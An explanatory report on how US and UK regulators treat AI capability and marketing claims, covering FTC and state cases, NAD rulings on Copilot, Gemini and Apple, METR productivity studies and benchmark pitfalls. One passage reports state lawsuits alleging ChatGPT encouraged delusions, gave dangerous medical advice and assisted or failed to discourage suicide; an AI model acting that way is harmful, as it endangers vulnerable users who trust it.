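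Growth Cave made claims about both earnings and its software. It sold people a way to earn money from online courses, and said its "AI software" would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of setting up and running one. According to the FTC's complaint, as quoted by DLA Piper, users had to upload advertisements, set appointments and write messages to customers by hand, so the claim about the software was false regardless of what users earned. The January 2026 settlement bans the defendants from selling business opportunities and from misrepresenting that a product will use AI to raise profits or efficiency. The judgments total $48,597,538, partly suspended because the defendants couldn't pay in full, according to Everything PR News.

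These schemes account for most of the total penalties for "deceptive AI claims". The judgments against Growth Cave, Air AI and FBA Machine come to about $82 million, much of it suspended. DoNotPay, Cox and Cox's two partners, which were charged only over claims about what their products or services did, paid about $1.1 million in total.

The FTC's case against Air AI involved some of the claims that the big AI companies also make. The complaint covered the marketing of AI agents and claims that they could replace human employees (DLA Piper, 2025). But the case ended in a settlement, so no court has ruled on how much of an employee's job a product must do before a seller can say that it replaces one.

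### The Rytr reversal

Rytr sells a writing tool that could produce customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC charged that Rytr gave users the means to deceive people with fake reviews, and the company accepted an order that barred it from offering any service for generating reviews. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to reexamine past orders and seek to change or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On December 22, 2025, the FTC set aside the Rytr order.

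The commissioners now concluded that the original complaint had described nothing illegal. The complaint hadn't alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive material itself, or that the company knew or should have known that customers would use the tool unlawfully. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman in 2025, had dissented from the original case, arguing that a tool isn't illegal just because someone could use it for fraud.

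The reversal didn't make it easier to lie about a product, because the charge against Rytr was not about what it told its customers. The FTC later settled with Growth Cave, Air AI and Cox. In the Cox case, it even revived the "means and instrumentalities" charge it had used against Rytr, but in a more traditional form. It accused the two smaller firms in that case of supplying Cox with false marketing material, which Cox then used on its own customers.

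### The 2026 proposal on accuracy

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a much broader view of what AI companies promise. Under its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which is still a proposal, a company may be deceiving its customers if it steers its system toward goals they wouldn't expect and doesn't tell them. The FTC argues that AI companies have marketed their systems as aiming for the best possible answer, that customers believe this, and that a company misleads them if its system secretly aims for something else. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), an advertising law firm, describes the FTC's example of a company that trains its model to change a correct answer to make up for "historical injustices".

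Under the proposal, a company doesn't break the law just because its chatbot's technical limits lead it to invent a court case. But DiResta notes that a company could still deceive people by misrepresenting how likely such mistakes are. This part of the proposal is the closest to an ordinary capability claim. Companies may pursue other goals if they disclose them clearly, and a line in the terms of service isn't enough. Inside Privacy (2026) observes that the FTC's earlier AI cases were largely about what a product could do, whereas this proposal is about the goals its makers designed it to pursue.

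The proposal is also part of a dispute over who should regulate AI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to address state laws that require companies to change truthful AI outputs. When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) named Colorado's AI law, which the commissioners believe could push companies to alter answers to avoid discriminatory results. They argue that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict.

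Ferguson, the proposal's chief supporter, presents it as protecting consumers from companies that subvert AI systems "for ideological ends". FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a think tank's comment, argues more generally that people now get medical, legal and financial guidance from AI, so the integrity of these systems has become a consumer protection issue. Sayyed, of the think tank TechFreedom, agrees that people who use AI for important decisions deserve to know if its makers designed it to pursue something else. A clear example would be a chatbot that recommended its owner's investment funds without disclosing the ownership.

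But Sayyed thinks the FTC has skipped steps in its own test. It infers a single promise from slogans by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, many of them puffery, and attributes that promise to the whole industry. The 1983 statement calls for evidence of what consumers understood when an implied claim isn't plain from the advertisement, but the FTC offers no survey. Its main evidence is that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. This may show that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about how companies train the models.

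The FTC could answer this criticism only by asking consumers. The pollsters who asked Americans how a chatbot produces its answers did not ask what people thought its makers wanted it to do. Sayyed also points out that many requests, such as those for marriage advice, have no single accurate answer, and that the FTC exempts undisclosed safety refusals without explaining why customers would expect those but not other goals.

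Other critics see a danger to free speech. In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller argues that what the FTC calls steering is editing in the Supreme Court's terms, and so is protected by the Constitution. He recalls that in 2004 the FTC refused to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to judge the content of the news. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) objects that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) raises similar concerns and adds that the policy would work against the administration's aim of encouraging innovation.

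The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes that reducing bias makes an AI system less accurate. If a hiring model underrates qualified women, for example, correcting the bias should improve its predictions. CyberScoop read dozens of comments critical of the FTC's proposal and found that even the agency's ideological allies worried about political censorship of AI.

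The comment period closed on July 31, 2026. Everything PR News still described the statement as a proposal in October. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC intends to apply existing law, so a court could reject the agency's interpretation.

### State and securities cases

States have their own bans on deceptive trade practices, and State of AI, an unofficial tracker, credits Texas with acting first. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a system that summarizes patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. At that rate, a hospital that produced 1,000 summaries a day would see a severe error about once every 100 days, and its doctors might reasonably stop checking for such errors. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed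 to explain how it defines and calculates such figures or to have an independent auditor check them. It paid no penalty and denied wrongdoing.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on October 14 (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that ChatGPT in fact encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

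These suits accuse OpenAI of deceiving people about ChatGPT's safety, which isn't quite the same as overstating its abilities. A parent who knows that ChatGPT can explain fractions may still wrongly believe that it is safe for her son to confide in. The allegation about medical advice comes closest to being about capability, because people who think a chatbot is safe to consult about their health probably also think its answers are good.

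Securities law protects investors rather than users, so a company can break it by exaggerating its AI to shareholders even if no customer hears the claim. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC settled, without a fine, with Presto Automation, which sold restaurants an AI system for taking orders. According to State of AI, Presto hadn't disclosed that another company developed and owned the technology, or that people had to step in far more often than it had suggested to investors. Fleischaker reports that investors have also brought several class actions over AI washing in 2026. However, federal law shields many forecasts from private suits if the company labels them as forecasts and gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong.

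### Why no leading developer has faced a capability charge

Neither the FTC, the SEC nor any state attorney general has publicly charged OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI with misrepresenting how well a model performs. In July 2023 The Washington Post published a demand for documents in which the FTC asked OpenAI for, among other things, any research on how well consumers understood how accurate its products were. No public charge followed. Italy's competition authority opened a case in 2025 against DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could make things up. It closed the case after DeepSeek agreed to improve its warnings.

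One explanation is that the FTC is now reluctant to interfere with AI companies. Under the AI Action Plan, it is supposed to avoid legal theories that burden innovation. Koenig (2026), in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*, reports that Ferguson told lawmakers in April 2026 that the agency shouldn't be an overarching AI regulator. This can't be the whole explanation, because the previous administration, which announced Operation AI Comply, didn't charge a leading developer either. Ferguson also doesn't trust the industry's claims, which he said in December 2025 were "not infrequently" "wildly inaccurate".

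The big companies may also make fewer claims that the FTC could prove false. Much of their advertising to the public is slogans, and their boldest statements about the future are opinions. When they publish numbers, they are often scores on named tests that outsiders can try to reproduce. Workado's 98% claim was easier to challenge because it gave a specific figure for an ordinary use, and independent testing contradicted it.

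Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, staff should look closely before bringing a case over a product that is inexpensive, bought often and easy to evaluate, because sellers of such products lose repeat customers if they lie. Sayyed suggests that this describes many AI services. Chatbots are inexpensive and used often, but they are only partly easy to evaluate, since a customer can see at once that a poem is bad but not that a legal citation is false.

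The cost of litigation probably matters too. All the companies in the FTC AI cases described here agreed to settle. If a company refuses to settle a case that rests only on the FTC Act, the agency has to win an order in its own administrative proceeding and then sue in federal court before it can get any money, according to DLA Piper. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford years in court, so it has less reason to settle than a small marketing firm. Victims of fraudulent business schemes also have receipts for what they paid, while the harm from believing that a chatbot is somewhat better than it is would be hard to add up.

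Agencies seldom explain why they didn't sue, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. The shortage of provably false claims and the cost of litigation fit the record best, because both applied under this administration and the last. Neither would protect a leading developer that published a specific, false figure about a product it was selling. OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers several weeks is specific enough for the FTC to ask what evidence the company had at the time.

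## What evidence a capability claim needs

The FTC could put that question to OpenAI because US sellers must have evidence for an objective claim before they make it. In a second policy statement in 1984, the FTC reasoned that sellers who state a fact about a product also imply that they have good grounds for it. Buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller had no such grounds. A company that advertises a guess therefore deceives its customers about its evidence, even if the guess is right.

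Suppose a company advertises in March that its app transcribes 95% of words correctly, then runs its first test in June. If the result is 96%, the company still broke the law in March, but the FTC would often decide a case wasn't worth bringing. If the result is 80%, the FTC could charge both that the claim was false and that the company had no basis for it. The commissioners may also use later evidence to judge how much the gaps in earlier tests mattered or to decide how broad an order should be, but they don't let a company put off testing until someone complains.

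The rule covers implied claims as well as explicit ones. If an ad cites evidence, with a phrase such as "tests prove" or "studies show", the seller must have at least that level of evidence.

A company must have this evidence but doesn't have to publish it. The FTC asks for it privately, and said in 1984 that it would rarely make such investigations public before they ended. So the FTC may have asked a leading AI developer for its evidence, even though there is no public case against one.

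### How much evidence is enough

When an ad doesn't promise any particular kind of evidence, the seller needs a "reasonable basis". The FTC decides what is reasonable by weighing six factors, which lawyers call the Pfizer factors after a 1972 case about a sunburn treatment:

- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
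- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

The factors compare the harm from false claims with the cost of proving true ones. For an app that "suggests ten party themes in under a minute", a few timed runs would probably be enough, because a slow app harms nobody. An app that "spots dangerous combinations of medicines" needs much more evidence. A missed combination could kill someone, pharmacists would expect thorough testing, and the company can cheaply run the app on combinations that doctors already know to be dangerous.

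The cost factor often counts against AI companies, because they can run thousands of questions through a chatbot overnight, while a drug maker may need years to test a pill. Finding out whether a product makes people better at their jobs costs more, because someone has to recruit workers and time them.

FTC orders, including the Workado order, often use the phrase "competent and reliable" evidence, and the FTC's training slides on substantiation list "competent and reliable" scientific evidence among the general principles. Orders typically define it as tests or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods that experts accept as accurate. Neither this phrase nor the Pfizer factors specify a minimum sample size or a margin of error, so a seller can't be sure in advance that its evidence is enough.

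### Evidence that fits the claim

Even a careful study can't support a claim about something it didn't measure. Advertising lawyers call the match between evidence and claim "fit". The *Monthly Case Report Summary* (2025) from BBB National Programs, the nonprofit that runs the NAD, describes a mouthwash that a company advertised as "Microbiome Safe" after testing it on five species of bacteria. The NAD recommended dropping the claim because those results didn't show that the mouthwash was safe for all the bacteria in a person's mouth.

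The National Advertising Division (2025) applied the same idea to claims on Microsoft's website about Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Excel and other office programs. Its conclusions differed from claim to claim. It closed the case in May 2025 and announced the decision in June.

| Claim | Microsoft's evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot can summarize large amounts of data and draft new content | Product demonstrations | Supported |
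| Copilot has no important limits on files (implied) | Data showing that few users ran into the limits | No extra disclosure needed |
| Copilot works "seamlessly" across a user's data (and, by implication, across apps) | Demonstrations in which users could copy text from one app to another | Disclose the limits of Business Chat |
| 67%, 70% and 75% of users "say they are more productive" | A survey of 885 users | Drop the claim or disclose its basis |
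| Everyday tasks are 29% faster and first drafts 43% faster | None reviewed, because Microsoft withdrew the claims | No ruling |

Copilot could summarize documents of up to about 80,000 words but rewrite only about 3,000. The NAD accepted that these limits didn't matter to the average user, because few people complained about them and few files exceeded them. But some users may have stopped trying long documents after their first one failed or after reading about the limit, which would lower both numbers.

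The NAD objected to "seamlessly" because of Business Chat, a chatbot that shared the Copilot name but could produce only text. A user who wanted a Word document or slides had to copy the text into the right program. Microsoft argued that its customers were mostly companies that could ask questions during a sales process of about nine months. The NAD replied that a salesperson's later explanation can't correct a misleading ad that brought the customer in.

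The productivity figures came from a survey of business customers who had used Copilot for three to six weeks, seven to ten weeks, or longer. Respondents rated how much they agreed with statements about its benefits on a five-point scale. The survey measured whether people felt more productive, and the NAD thought their answers might be biased because they knew Copilot was supposed to make them more productive. Selection may also explain part of the rise from 67% to 75%. If people who found Copilot useless stopped using it early, those still using it after ten weeks would be more enthusiastic even if nobody had changed their mind.

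Microsoft's claim was literally true, because 75% of the people who had used Copilot longest did say it. But the NAD concluded that exact percentages tied to exact periods conveyed an objective result, even with the word "say". The NAD relied on its own judgment of how readers would understand the claim, without a consumer survey, so Microsoft had some room to disagree. Microsoft welcomed the finding that it had robust evidence for what Copilot could do. It disagreed with the NAD about the claim's phrasing but promised to follow the recommendations.

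The UK Department for Business and Trade also ran a pilot of Microsoft Copilot. *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* (Ticong, 2025) reported that staff were largely satisfied with the product but that the department found no evidence of productivity gains. This doesn't prove there were none, but the satisfaction scores alone would have given a more favorable picture of the product.

### Feeling faster and being faster

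An experiment that METR ran between February and June 2025 illustrates the gap between perceived and measured productivity (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects in the study. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic models that were among the best available at the time.

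| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterward | 20% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, developers expected to take 76 minutes with AI and later believed they had taken 80, but they took 119. They misjudged the overall effect even though they had recorded their own times for each task. A seller who surveyed them could have reported a 20% speed-up among professionals with months of experience using the tools.

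The measured slowdown is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, and the result came from a few experts working on code they knew extremely well. Becker and colleagues warned that AI could speed up people on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The experiment shows that a survey can't establish whether Copilot's users were right about themselves, but it doesn't show that they were wrong, since they were doing different work with a different product.

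Microsoft could have afforded a similar experiment. At $150 an hour, 246 tasks averaging two hours each come to about $74,000 in pay.

#### What METR found later

The 19% slowdown is now a historical result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, but the design stopped working because newer tools had become so popular. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, even when paid, though METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

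METR (2026) found that ten developers from the first experiment now took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), while 47 new recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out no effect, but both probably understate the benefit because the most enthusiastic users and the most suitable tasks were missing. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but can't say by how much. Critics who still cite the 19% slowdown as a fact about current AI are relying on outdated evidence, as are sellers who advertise a test of an old version.

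METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR (2026) suggests that these figures differ because AI makes it quick to build things, such as an interactive dashboard, that would have taken much longer by hand but don't matter much to the project. Working three times as fast is therefore different from being three times as productive. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 experiment, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

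METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot that avoided the problem of asking people to work without AI. The researchers gave everyone the same job, making a model-training script run faster, and randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, got as far in about 4.4 hours as people using Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This would support the claim that Fable 5 helped people do this job faster than Opus 4.6 did, but not the claim that AI made them 1.8 times faster, because nobody in the pilot worked without it.

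#### More code and more work

Sellers of coding tools often count lines of code, because computers record them automatically. In the 2025 experiment, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, even though they finished their tasks more slowly. An advertisement based on lines of code would have presented the slowdown as a gain. Counting code can also overstate how much more software developers release. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code, but the increase in software they released was smaller.

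Anthropic's eightfold increase in code, mentioned earlier, compares the second quarter of 2026 with the years 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the increase implied for research. In all his economic models, a researcher's effective output more than doubled if each line of code was as useful and concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the 2025 finding gives a reason to doubt that the code is still as concise.

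A company can have relevant evidence that the public never sees. METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewing about 15 employees, and estimated that the company's pace of progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, to keep it from other developers. If Anthropic advertised the doubling, it could show the FTC those records, but its customers would have to trust METR.

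### Demonstrations and features that don't exist yet

A demonstration also has to match the claim. When Google launched its Gemini model in December 2023, it released a video in which Gemini seemed to watch a person's hands and chat about what it saw, recognizing drawings, inventing games and spotting a sleight-of-hand trick. Google had actually used still images and written prompts, according to Advertising Week.

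Google's Gemini video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout". The law firm Kelley Drye notes that viewers who clicked "more" under the video could also read that Google had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers, and could follow a link to a blog post about how it made the video. Viewers could learn from these notes that Gemini was slower than it looked, but only the blog post could correct the impression that it was responding to speech and live video.

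The National Advertising Division (NAD) asked Google whether the video accurately showed Gemini's performance and speed. Google agreed to unlist the video so that people would find it only alongside the blog post (BBB National Programs, *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video*, 2024). The NAD therefore never ruled on whether the video was misleading.

The Apple case concerned AI features that Apple's website described under the heading "Apple Intelligence. Available Now" before all of them were available. Apple had announced the features, collectively called Apple Intelligence, in June 2024 for its next iPhones, which went on sale that September. The first features arrived on October 28, the image tools and a link to ChatGPT on December 11, and a feature that puts important notifications first on March 31, 2025. A more capable version of Siri, Apple's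 voice assistant, still hadn't appeared when the NAD decided the case in April 2025.

Apple pointed to a footnote that said some features would arrive in the coming months. The National Advertising Division (NAD, 2025) found the footnote too inconspicuous and noted that it contradicted the heading. Most of the features worked by the time of the decision, but the NAD found that Apple had lacked support for the claims when it made them. During the case, Apple withdrew a commercial showing the new Siri and added a bold notice under each Siri feature saying it was still in development. The NAD considered the notice clear enough. Apple disagreed with the findings about features that had since arrived, but agreed to follow the recommendations.

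The NAD doesn't expect advertisers to list every limitation. It let Microsoft leave Copilot's file limits out of the claims themselves. But it told Horizon Brands, which sells an AI baby monitor, to state clearly that the detection features worked only at certain camera distances and with enough pixels, according to Advertising Week. A parent who puts the camera too far away might never find out that it can't detect anything. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists claims that consumers can't evaluate for themselves among the NAD's reasons for opening a case without a competitor's complaint.

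Companies can ignore the NAD's recommendations, and its approval doesn't protect them from the FTC. But its decisions describe the evidence in more detail than most FTC settlements, and they cover larger companies.

### What the UK regulator advises

The UK's advertising code also requires sellers to hold evidence for objective claims. In August 2026 the ASA's *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* explained how the code applies to AI assistants. One example is an app advertised as able to work out the nutrients in a meal from a photo. If the seller can't show that the app is accurate, the ad could be misleading, or even irresponsible if it leads people to eat badly.

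The ASA may treat vague promises of productivity as puffery. As an example, it cites a car insurer's claim that its policy "really solves your problems", which it had allowed. In the UK, "boosts your productivity" may therefore need no evidence, but a specific figure such as "75% more productive" would. This is consistent with the Copilot decision, because Microsoft had given percentages.

The ASA is stricter where people could get hurt. It advises sellers not to imply that an AI service can replace a qualified therapist, and it strongly discourages presenting such a service as suitable for a crisis. It also warns against ads that promise income for little effort or show students handing in AI-written essays. The guidance covers only ads, since the ASA has no power over how the products behave. It doesn't specify how accurate a meal-scanning app has to be or how a seller should test it.

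### An example: "resolves 80% of customer requests without a human"

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that answers customers of online shops, and wants to advertise that the agent "resolves 80% of customer requests without a human". The claim is objective, and the evidence is easy to collect because the company already has a record of every conversation. Under the Pfizer factors, the FTC would probably expect a proper count of the requests the agent resolved without a human.

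The first thing to settle is what "resolves" means. Many companies would count every conversation that ended without a human joining in. Imagine that 1,000 requests turned out like this:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent solved the problem | 590 |
| The agent gave a wrong answer and the customer left | 60 |
| The customer gave up | 150 |
| A human took over | 200 |

No human was involved in 800 of these conversations, but the agent resolved only 590. Customers will take "resolves" to mean that the problem was solved, so the evidence supports a claim of 59%. To measure this, people without a stake in the result should read the conversations and check whether each customer got the refund or parcel. They should also check whether customers came back with the same problem within a set period, such as a week.

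The company must also decide which requests to count. If it sends complaints and disputed payments straight to staff, the agent may receive only 70% of all requests. Resolving 80% of those means resolving 56% of the total. The company could advertise the 80% figure if it stated in the claim itself that the figure covers only requests the agent is allowed to handle.

The sample should be a random selection from all the shops that use the agent, over a period that includes busy weeks. If the result is 80%, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 independent requests and about eight with 100. Requests from the same shop aren't independent, because an agent given a poorly written returns policy will fail repeatedly on the same question. If the correlation within shops is 0.1, then 50 requests from each of 20 shops are equivalent to 1,000 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 170 independent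 requests, and the margin of error grows to about six points. The company could still fairly claim "about 80%", but not "more than 80%".

An average can be accurate and still mislead individual buyers. If an AI agent resolves 90% of requests to clothing shops and 50% of requests to banks, and three quarters of all requests go to clothing shops, the average is 80%. A bank that buys the agent expecting 80% will be disappointed. The company selling it should therefore advertise the range or a separate figure for each type of business.

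The test also has to use the version on sale, set up the way customers would set it up. If the agent was allowed to issue refunds during the test, but most shops don't allow this, the result won't apply to those shops. A supportable claim might read: "Resolved 80% of requests to 20 clothing shops in September 2026, with refunds switched on." The company would keep the sample, the grading rules and the version number on file, and would repeat the test after replacing the model.

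### When a benchmark score supports a claim about everyday use

A company that writes "our model scored 70% on this test" needs only to describe the test and its result accurately. It needs more evidence if it puts the score under a headline such as "Does your coding for you", because readers will take the score as evidence about their own work. The NAD asks whether the conditions of a test match ordinary use. It prefers standard tests, but sometimes accepts a company's own test if the technology is too new for a standard one to exist. An AI benchmark can differ from ordinary use in several ways.

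#### The model has seen the questions

Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contained the test questions or their answers. Suppose a benchmark has 500 problems and 100 of them were in the training data. The model solves all of those and 60% of the rest, so it scores 68%. A customer whose problems are all new should expect 60%. Usually only the seller can search the training data, so outsiders may not be able to tell how much of a score comes from memorization.

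Test tasks can also be too similar to a model's training data without being identical to anything in it. In one study of coding assistants, developers with AI finished 56% faster, but their task was to write a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues point out that the model's training data probably contains many similar programs, which may have given the AI an unfair advantage. Results on questions written after the model was trained and kept private until the test are better evidence for a claim about new work.

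#### The test uses a special setup

Developers often test a model with software built for the benchmark, a large computing budget or several attempts at each question. If a model solves each problem half the time, and the company counts a success when any of five independent attempts works, the score will be about 97%. A customer gets the same benefit only with a reliable way to pick out a correct attempt. A programmer with good automatic tests may have one, but someone asking for legal advice usually doesn't.

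A special setup can be a legitimate way to find out what a model can do, and customers may be able to buy it. But if the subscription on sale doesn't include the setup's software or computing budget, the seller should test the subscription.

#### The score leaves out part of the job

Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can grade easily. When METR tried early autonomous agents on some of the projects in its 2025 experiment, they often got the main function right but left out documentation and tests, or broke the project's style rules. Such work would pass a benchmark that checks only whether the code runs, even though the project's maintainer would send it back.

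Tests can also understate how useful a product is. A model that fails a task alone may still save a person hours if they can see where it went wrong and fix it. A low score on a test of unaided work is therefore weak evidence that a product is useless as an assistant.

#### The test has become too easy

When most leading models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, it can no longer show which is better. In a 2025 conference talk summarized by AI Engineer, Joel Becker of METR said GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was nearing that point. Tests of long tasks have the same problem. According to Understanding AI, the interval around METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide partly because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to locate its limit. METR's David Rein wrote of such results, "When we say the measurement is extremely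 noisy, we really mean it." A company that advertised the 12-hour estimate without the interval would be claiming more precision than METR did.

#### The product has changed since the test

After testing a chatbot, a company may replace the model behind it, shorten its answers to save money or add new safety rules. Any of these changes could make the product better or worse than it was in the test. METR's comparison of Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 suggests how much a change of model can matter, since switching models cut the time for the same job nearly in half. A seller that switches customers to a cheaper model at busy times would need to test that model too.

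A benchmark best supports a claim about everyday use when someone has checked whether its scores match everyday performance. The company with the customer service agent could run its benchmark on five versions of the agent, then measure how many real requests each one resolved. If the versions with higher scores also resolved more requests, a higher score for the next version would be good evidence that it is better. The company would still need to count real requests to support the "80%" figure.

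## Proposals for stronger evidence and disclosure rules

US sellers must already have evidence for an objective claim, but customers rarely see it, and the FTC usually sees it only if it asks. Several bills and academic papers from 2025 and 2026 propose making more of this evidence public or having someone other than the seller check it. Most of these proposals cover AI models in general, and few cover advertisements.

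### Files of evidence

A simple reform would require companies to keep a file for each capability claim, recording the exact wording, the product version, the test, the result and the date. An investigator could then quickly see whether the evidence came before the advertisement. No bill introduced in Congress in 2025 or 2026 seems to require this. Among academic proposals, *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) comes fairly close. It asks researchers to develop measures of claimed versus actual capability, and suggests using AI to search marketing material for claims that don't match a system's performance. This is a research agenda rather than a rule, and the search would work only with a trustworthy record of the system's performance.

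The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require a file for each model instead. The FTC would have a year to write regulations under which developers submit information to the agency and publish some of it in a "consumer-friendly format". The information would include:

- the model's intended purposes and foreseen limitations
- its version and release date
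- its performance on public or industry-standard benchmarks, including how it handles risky questions on subjects such as medicine, loans and elections

Developers could report their own test results without an outside audit. They could also redact details to protect security, if they identified and justified each redaction. The FTC could seek fines for a violation without first winning an order against the company, which would remove one of the obstacles it faces in ordinary deception cases.

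The bill covers models that have more than 10 million monthly users, were trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or meet one of two other tests. It exempts fully open-source models. A company whose app runs on another developer's model might only have to link to that developer's page and describe its own significant changes. The bill doesn't require a company's advertisements to match what it files. Donald Beyer, a Democrat, introduced it on March 26, 2026, with one Republican and one Democratic cosponsor. Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* page lists the bill's referral to a committee that day as the latest action.

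### Testing by independent parties

The *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a US Senate bill, addresses claims more directly. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, write guidelines for outside evaluators. Part of the evaluators' job would be "verifying claims" about what a system does, including whether it is fit for its intended purpose. An evaluator would need relevant expertise, could not share owners or employees with the company it evaluates, and would have to show financial independence from it. The bill doesn't specify whether an evaluator counts as independent if the company pays for the test.

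The VET Artificial Intelligence Act would set voluntary guidelines for independent testing, so a company with a weak product could choose not to have it tested. The bill might still help buyers by giving "independently tested" an agreed meaning. It would also set up a study of whether there are enough competent evaluators. Senators John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican, introduced it in July 2025, and two more senators, one from each party, joined them in February 2026. PolicyRisk's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* page lists no roll-call votes.

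### Rules for reporting benchmarks

Companies publish many benchmark scores but often leave out the details readers need to check them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents an online tool that gathers 101,955 reported results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result was missing. This figure does not measure how many scores are wrong.

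Researchers have written standards for what developers should report about their tests, including *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with that standard and found that reporting practices varied considerably. Developers could fill some of the gaps with little effort, for example by stating the number of questions in a test or how human experts scored on it. Buyers would want the same details about a programming or law score. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, finds that following such standards remains "voluntary, uneven, and largely unaudited".

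Two papers propose making some reporting compulsory. One of them, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), argues that developers who receive substantial public computing support from India's government should have to report scores on a fixed set of benchmarks. They would also have to disclose test conditions such as prompts and tools, have outsiders run some of the tests, and repeat the tests as the model changes. Private developers without that support would be exempt.

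*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes a disclosure rule for companies that use benchmark scores to show they comply with a regulation. They would have to disclose how difficult the questions are, whether anyone has checked for contamination, who wrote the hardest questions and when the benchmark last changed substantially. The rule would not cover scores in ordinary advertisements. The paper calls transparency "a weak governance instrument" but a precondition for stronger ones.

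### Names and demonstrations

The CHATBOT Act, which Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in March 2026, would restrict chatbot names that imply a professional license. According to Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks AI bills, it would ban chatbot advertising that a reasonable user would take to imply such a license. The ban would also cover the chatbot's own output. State attorneys general could sue for customers' actual losses or up to $5,000 per violation, according to congress.wiki.

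Under the bill, an app called "AI Doctor" might have to change its name or make clear that no licensed doctor is involved. The bill probably wouldn't cover "Copilot" or "AI employee", because those names don't suggest a license. California's law on naming driver assistance features is a better model for such names, because its test is whether a reasonable person would be misled about what the car can do.

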